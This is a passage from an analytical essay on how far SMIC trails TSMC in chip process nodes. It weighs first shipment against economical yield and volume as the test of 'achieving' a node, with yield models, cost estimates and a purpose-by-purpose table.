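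Two processes are weak evidence of a trend, and SMIC's speed could change in either direction. A follower knows which techniques have worked and can sometimes skip a step. SMIC could also gain ground if TSMC slows down. But TSMC used EUV for every process after N7 in the table above, so SMIC cannot follow the same path without EUV machines. A working Chinese EUV machine would probably speed SMIC up, though it would not change the gaps for processes SMIC has already achieved.

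Ahmad and Wagner expect the move to N+4, which would match N5's density, to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3 and probably to take longer. They conclude that China is still advancing but not closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC. N+5, which would move power wiring to the back of the chip, could reach about 164 MTr/mm².

If the first N+4 product is Huawei's Ascend 970 and it arrives in late 2028 as planned, SMIC will have reached N5's density about eight years after TSMC. If a phone chip comes first, at the end of 2027, the gap would be about seven years. Either would be a longer delay in first shipment than SMIC had with N+2 or N+3, even without considering yield or cost.

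## Which criterion suits which question

Analysts rarely state their criterion, but readers can usually infer it from the dates they give. Patel, Ahmad and Xie credited SMIC with 7nm in September 2023, two weeks after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. LaPedus accepted in June 2025 that SMIC could make 5nm chips in small quantities, but considered China "stuck" at 7nm until yields improved. TechInsights has used both criteria. In 2022 it cited a mining chip as evidence that SMIC had reached 7nm, but in 2025 it would not credit SMIC with 5nm until the process could run at scale.

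### The case for counting first shipment

One reason to count the first sale is that a working product shows the hardest engineering is done. Dylan Patel told Zhang and Schneider that a phone processor contains almost every kind of circuit, including a modem, graphics, image processing and AI cores, while the earlier mining chip had only a narrow range. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, added that SMIC had done under restrictions what Intel had failed to do for years.

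Intel's experience is the best objection to using first shipment as the criterion. When Intel postponed volume production of its 10nm chips in 2018, it was already shipping small numbers of them. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) reports that Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the company understood the yield problems and had fixes for them, but needed time to put them in place. For Intel, a large part of the hard engineering came after the first chips. A single phone model in 2023 couldn't show whether SMIC was in the same position. The 100 million Kirin products that Huawei has announced since then make it much less likely that SMIC is in that position with N+2.

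People who count the first sale also expect yield to rise with practice. TSMC says every additional wafer helps its engineers locate defects and learn how to remove them. By 2019 it had learned enough from 7nm production to apply its stricter quality system for car chips to the process. A TSMC chart described by Tom's Hardware shows defect density falling on each of the company's recent generations as production increased, though at different speeds. Patel, Ahmad and Xie expected Huawei to order enough phone chips for SMIC to learn from, as Apple does for TSMC.

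But SMIC has had much less practice. TSMC made a billion 7nm dies in 27 months, while Huawei took more than three years to sell a tenth as many Kirin products. TSMC could also buy any machine it wanted and have the supplier maintain it. TSMC's curves are a reason to think SMIC will probably improve, but they are little help in predicting how fast or how far.

The remaining argument is that a state that wants the chips will pay for the waste. Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is about 30 percent of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer, so each wafer would cost 17 to 18 percent more, which they rounded to 20 percent. They considered this economical given China's subsidies.

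Their 20 percent figure doesn't account for chips that fail. Asia Times cited engineers who guessed that SMIC's 5nm yield would be 30 to 40 percent, and it gave 80 percent for TSMC's. If both figures applied to similar dies, a good chip from SMIC would cost 1.2 × 80/35, or about 2.7 times as much, using the midpoint of SMIC's range. That is not far from the "several times" that the same engineers expected, and most of the increase comes from low yield. The comparison is rough because TSMC's 80 percent was for a test chip.

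China can probably afford this for some products, but not for everything. Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School said in an interview for *The State of China's Semiconductor Industry* (Kuo, 2023) that local governments had funded less of the third round of China's national chip fund. He expected the central government to find the money, but to face harder choices later between chips and priorities such as the military. The stronger objection is that China can't buy the machines that export controls block, however much it spends.

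### The case for counting only economical production

LaPedus's standard makes sense if a new node is meant to provide cheaper or better chips in quantity. A process that does neither has little effect on the market, even if it works well in a laboratory. By this reasoning, the date when TSMC's customers could order millions of 7nm chips matters more than the date when the first one worked.

But "better" depends on what else the buyer can get. Ahmad and Wagner recount that after Huawei lost access to TSMC, it bought phone processors from Qualcomm, but export controls limited it to versions without 5G. A 5G chip from SMIC was an improvement on those, even if it cost more than the same chip from TSMC would have. A node can therefore be useful to a buyer in Huawei's position long before it is competitive.

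Sceptics also argue that low yield and high cost are unavoidable in any advanced process without EUV. The Lowy Institute's *Are US export controls making China’s chip industry more innovative?* reports that some analysts doubted the commercial viability of SMIC's 7nm process for this reason. TSMC's N7 is a strong counterexample at 7nm, but the claim is much more plausible for more advanced processes.

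The third argument concerns machines. Patel, Ahmad and Xie heard that SMIC would have 15 immersion machines in its first 7nm factory. They assumed, conservatively, that each could expose 165 wafer layers an hour and that a wafer needed 60 layers:

15 × 165 × 720 hours a month / 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers a month

If a denser process needs 72 layers, the same machines complete only about 25,000 wafers. If its defect density is also 0.24 per cm² instead of 0.14, each wafer gives 54 good 400 mm² AI dies instead of 82. Together, these changes reduce the output of good dies by about 45 percent. A subsidy can cover the cost of the lost dies, but SMIC can replace them only if it can get more machines.

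How much this matters depends on how scarce the machines are. Patel, Ahmad and Xie thought in 2023 that SMIC had well over 30 advanced immersion machines, with many more on order, and that the restrictions hardly limited its capacity. Fuller expected capacity to be limited if China received no further advanced DUV equipment. Chinese suppliers could eventually ease the shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC has been running a domestic immersion machine since September 2025, but the machine is on trial and so adds little to output.

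Huawei can also waste less by changing its chip designs. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that joining smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese AI chips reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability. This weakens the argument from scarcity, though packaging causes yield losses too.

### Whether low yield is a stage or a ceiling

Much of the disagreement depends on whether SMIC's low yield is temporary. If it is, the first sale is an early sign of economical production, and the process will eventually meet both criteria. If a DUV process can never yield well, it may never meet the criterion of economical volume production, and the first sale tells us little about later output.

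TSMC's N7, which reached a mature yield within three quarters without EUV, is the best evidence against a ceiling at 7nm. According to Patel, Ahmad and Xie, TSMC expanded N7 production to more than 100,000 wafers a month with ASML's 1980i, an immersion machine that China could still import in 2023. TSMC reported similar yields for N7+, which uses EUV, so EUV gave no obvious advantage at this level, although N7 had been in production for a year longer.

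TSMC's N7 process suggests that quadruple patterning can work well. Ahmad and Wagner note that N7's fins are generally listed at a pitch of 33 nm. Double patterning with DUV reaches only about 38 nm, so TSMC must have used a more demanding technique for the fins. But fins form a regular grid, and wires are harder to make because the chipmaker has to cut them to many different lengths and fill narrow trenches with copper.

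SMIC's later processes differ from N7 in their wires. The next table lists DUV-only processes by how many wiring layers are too fine for double patterning. The N7 row is based on the assumption that N7's wires match N6's, and the N+4 row is based on Ahmad and Wagner's projection.

| Process | Finest wires (nm) | Wiring layers below 38 nm | What happened to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 40 | None | Defect density of 0.09 in three quarters |
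| SMIC N+2 | 40 | None | Disputed, possibly 0.14 by early 2025 |
| Intel 10nm | 36 | At least one | Poor at first sale, then improved over several years |
| SMIC N+3 | 32.5 | One | Not known |
| SMIC N+4 | About 33 | Up to three | Not yet in production |

N+2 resembles N7, so its yield could plausibly approach N7's with enough practice. N+3 is closer to Intel's 10nm process, whose dimensions appear in slides by Mistry (2017). Intel sometimes needed four, five or six patterning steps for a single feature. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC and Huawei could use quadruple patterning for China-made 5nm chips* calls quadruple patterning a major reason Intel's first 10nm generation failed.

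Intel's 10nm yield was low for a long time before it improved, and even then it was disappointing. *Intel CFO* (Cutress, 2020) reports that Intel's finance chief, George Davis, described yields as steadily improving while warning about 10nm's lower productivity. By July 2021 the cost of a 10nm wafer had fallen 45 percent in a year, according to HotHardware's *Intel 10nm Fab Capacity Outpaces 14nm*, but the process never became as good as Intel had hoped.

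A simple model shows how this can happen. It assumes that every fatal flaw comes from a lithography pass and that a process with 60 passes has N7's defect density of 0.09 flaws per cm², so each pass adds 0.0015. The table shows the effect of 12 more passes on a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030 (140 mm²) and on a 400 mm² AI die.

| The 12 extra passes | D0 (per cm²) | Yield at 140 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² |
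|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.09 | 88% | 70% |
| As clean as the other 60 | 0.108 | 86% | 65% |
| Ten times as many flaws each | 0.27 | 69% | 34% |

Adding steps lowers yield by only a few percentage points if SMIC can make the new steps as free of defects as the old ones. If the new steps continue to cause many more defects, the phone chip is still usable but two-thirds of the AI dies fail. The outcome depends on how much SMIC can improve the hardest few steps with practice, and nobody outside SMIC has published the data needed to tell.

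TechInsights has doubts about making large AI chips on N+3 because DUV has limits and the process is new. These two reasons lead to different forecasts, because experience can solve the problems of a new process but not remove the limits of DUV. However, Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make about a million Ascend 950s in 2026, probably on N+3. If so, SMIC can supply AI chips on N+3 in quantity, although the yield could still be poor.

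Burn Lin, who first proposed immersion lithography, combines the two sides. In October 2023 he said that SMIC should be able to reach 5nm with machines it already had, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei, SMIC chip advances cannot be stopped by ‘futile’ US sanctions*. But he warned that this would take at least fourfold patterning, which is slow and expensive, Sohail reports in *‘Chip Guru’ Believes It Is Possible For Huawei To Make a 5nm SoC*. Lin thought even sixfold patterning was possible, with the same drawbacks. The original report by Chen and Hsiao uses the stronger phrase "prohibitively costly" in its headline, *Restricting TSMC benefits SMIC, multi-patterning prohibitively costly, said lithography guru*.

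Lin was discussing 5nm, so the warning applies more to N+4 than to N+3, which is well short of 5nm density. Ahmad and Wagner reach a similar conclusion about N+4. To keep its cells routable, SMIC would probably have to tighten the third wiring layer from 40 to about 35 nm, which needs quadruple patterning. The second layer would need it too, unless SMIC spaced those wires more widely and accepted less flexible designs. Each change is plausible by itself, and Intel has already made gates at N+4's projected 54 nm pitch without EUV. Making them all together would cost more and leave less margin for error.

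Yield can also fall for reasons unrelated to light. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chip tools* reports that SMIC lost yield in 2025 because of problems with equipment maintenance. Some of its foreign machines were reportedly idle because sanctioned suppliers no longer provided spare parts and service on normal terms. Inspection and measurement machines are especially difficult to replace, and a foundry learns less from each wafer if it can't see its defects clearly. Fuller told Kuo that these machines directly affect yield, that buyers are wary of unproven suppliers, and that Chinese companies had made very little progress beyond simple tasks.

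There is little direct evidence of a yield ceiling. In *SiCarrier bets on DUV for 5nm chips as SMIC's yield stalls* (March 2025), Lee and Li put SMIC's yield at a third of TSMC's and implied that it had stopped improving. But the Financial Times had reported nearly the same ratio a year earlier, so the figure may have been old. It also conflicts with the newspaper's February 2025 report that Ascend yields had doubled.

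Low yield at N+2 looks temporary. Intel's history suggests that yield at N+3 will improve for several years, then level off below what a similar process with EUV would reach. The risk that yield stays too low for economical production is higher at N+4, but this is a forecast, since nobody has seen that process.

### Whether the chips are a demonstration

When the Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC was preparing 5nm chips for Huawei, Fuller asked whether this could be "just a demonstration" for the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2026, TechInsights similarly suggested that China might continue with N+3 for national pride even if it failed commercially.

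Later shipments make it unlikely that N+3 was mainly a demonstration to impress officials. A demonstration needs only one phone model or a few thousand chips. Huawei has used N+3 in the Mate 80 series and apparently in the stacked processor of its 2026 flagships, and it probably uses it for AI chips too.

But Fuller's question was partly justified. SMIC was supposed to be mass-producing 5nm chips in 2024, but the first phone with an N+3 chip appeared in late 2025, and the chip's density was well below that of 5nm chips. Even large shipments don't rule out political motives, because a government can pay for millions of chips. Fuller's other remark, that the plan might work if money were no object, is harder to test. Huawei clearly wants the chips, but its purchases aren't evidence of how much of the cost the state bears.

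### Matching the criterion to the purpose

People ask about SMIC for different reasons, so neither argument settles what "achieved" should mean in general. The next table gives a suitable test for each of five purposes.

| Purpose | Suitable test | SMIC's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand military chips | A working, reliable chip | Passed on N+2 and N+3 |
| Phones for a protected market | Cost to Huawei, and millions of chips a month | Probably passed on N+2 |
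| Hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators | Good large dies per month | Probably passed |
| Exports at world prices | Yield, cost and volume together | Not passed |
| Forecasting the next node | Past first shipments and the difficulty of the next step | N+4 likely to take longer than N+3 |

For a small military order, yield and cost hardly matter. If SMIC had to supply 5,000 working chips of 140 mm² and only 10 percent of those it made worked, it would use about 111 wafers. At the $14,500 a wafer assumed earlier, they would cost $1.6 million. The shipment criterion may be too strict for this case, since a military chip might never go on sale where a teardown firm could buy it.

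Some military uses require large chip orders, though. The United States justified its October 2022 chip export restrictions partly on the grounds that China used supercomputers to design weapons and speed up military decisions. Those uses need many AI accelerators, so the third row of the table is a better guide than the first.

For phones in a protected market, the important questions are whether Huawei can afford the chips and get enough of them. It is best to decide in advance how many would be enough. In September 2023 van Gerven cited an estimate by the brokerage Haitong International that Huawei planned to release 15 million smartphones that year and 70 million in 2024. Huawei's Kirin products have sold at only about half that rate. SMIC might therefore be judged to have fallen short if the threshold were Haitong's figures, but it would easily have met a threshold of a million chips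 a month. The comparison with Haitong's estimate is imperfect because some of the phones in it may have been meant to use other chips.

For AI accelerators, how much yield matters depends on how many are needed. Suppose Huawei wants 300,000 a year, each with two 400 mm² dies. Ignoring packaging losses, SMIC would need about 600 wafers a month at a defect density of 0.14, or 4,500 at 0.65. Even the lowest estimate of China's advanced capacity would cover 4,500, though other chips would be displaced. Three million accelerators would take 6,100 to 45,000 wafers a month, and a poor yield could make the plan impossible. A shipment date therefore doesn't help in judging whether SMIC can make enough chips, and neither does a yield figure without a wafer count.

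Exports at world prices are the clearest case for requiring economical production. A foreign customer who can buy from TSMC has no reason to pay more to cover the cost of SMIC's failed dies. But an export sale alone would not prove that SMIC had met that criterion, because the state could subsidize the price, or the customer might be in a country that can't buy the best foreign chips.

Choosing a criterion for forecasts is harder, because both have misled people. Patel, Ahmad and Xie counted the first sale and predicted in 2023 that SMIC could make large AI dies within two years, which was roughly right. They also expected a true 5nm chip, with more than 130 million transistors per mm², in 2025 or 2026, but SMIC's N+3 process reached only 113 million. LaPedus required production at scale and thought China was stuck, but chips made on a denser process were in phones six months later. There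 is no good evidence that SMIC's yield on N+2 had matched TSMC's when it shipped N+3, so a company can evidently ship one node before it can produce the previous one economically.

First shipments are the better guide to when the next process will appear, and yield is the better guide to how many chips it will supply. But the next product may not need a new process. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) quotes Kitty Fok, who runs the research firm IDC in China, on Huawei's plan to gain performance through stacking and shorter connections. Fok thought the plan could offer China's industry a new reference point for overcoming the limits of its process nodes. If stacking works well, Huawei might need N+4 less and delay it, so a late N+4 would be weak evidence of trouble at SMIC.

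### One number, a range or a profile

No criterion suits every purpose, but combining the results into a range could mislead readers. At 7nm, SMIC's gap runs from three years to more than eight, depending on the criterion. Readers usually take a range to express uncertainty about one quantity, with the true value probably near the middle. Most of this spread comes from asking different questions, and the midpoint, about five and a half years, is not the answer to any particular one. The eight-year figure is also only a minimum, and it is still growing.

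A profile, which gives separate results for shipment, yield, cost and volume, avoids that mistake. It would show that SMIC is about five years behind in phones and at least eight years behind in competitive production. Readers could use the result most relevant to their decision, but advocates could also cite only the one that supports their case. A profile is also too long for a headline and can't rank two companies if each leads on a different measure. Several entries for N+3 would be blank because SMIC doesn't publish the data.

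The DoD's manufacturing readiness scale is a compromise, since its single number reflects cost and quality as well as a working product. N+2 could be at level 10, full-rate production, for phone chips and only at level 9 for large AI dies, so anyone citing the score would still have to name the product. A single score would also leave out the dates, which people want when they ask how many years China is behind.

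For most purposes, a single figure is good enough if it includes the criterion, product and process. For example, a reader can check "4.9 years behind in selling a phone with a 7nm-class chip". That figure doesn't show whether SMIC could make the same chip at a competitive price, so anyone deciding about exports would need a second figure.
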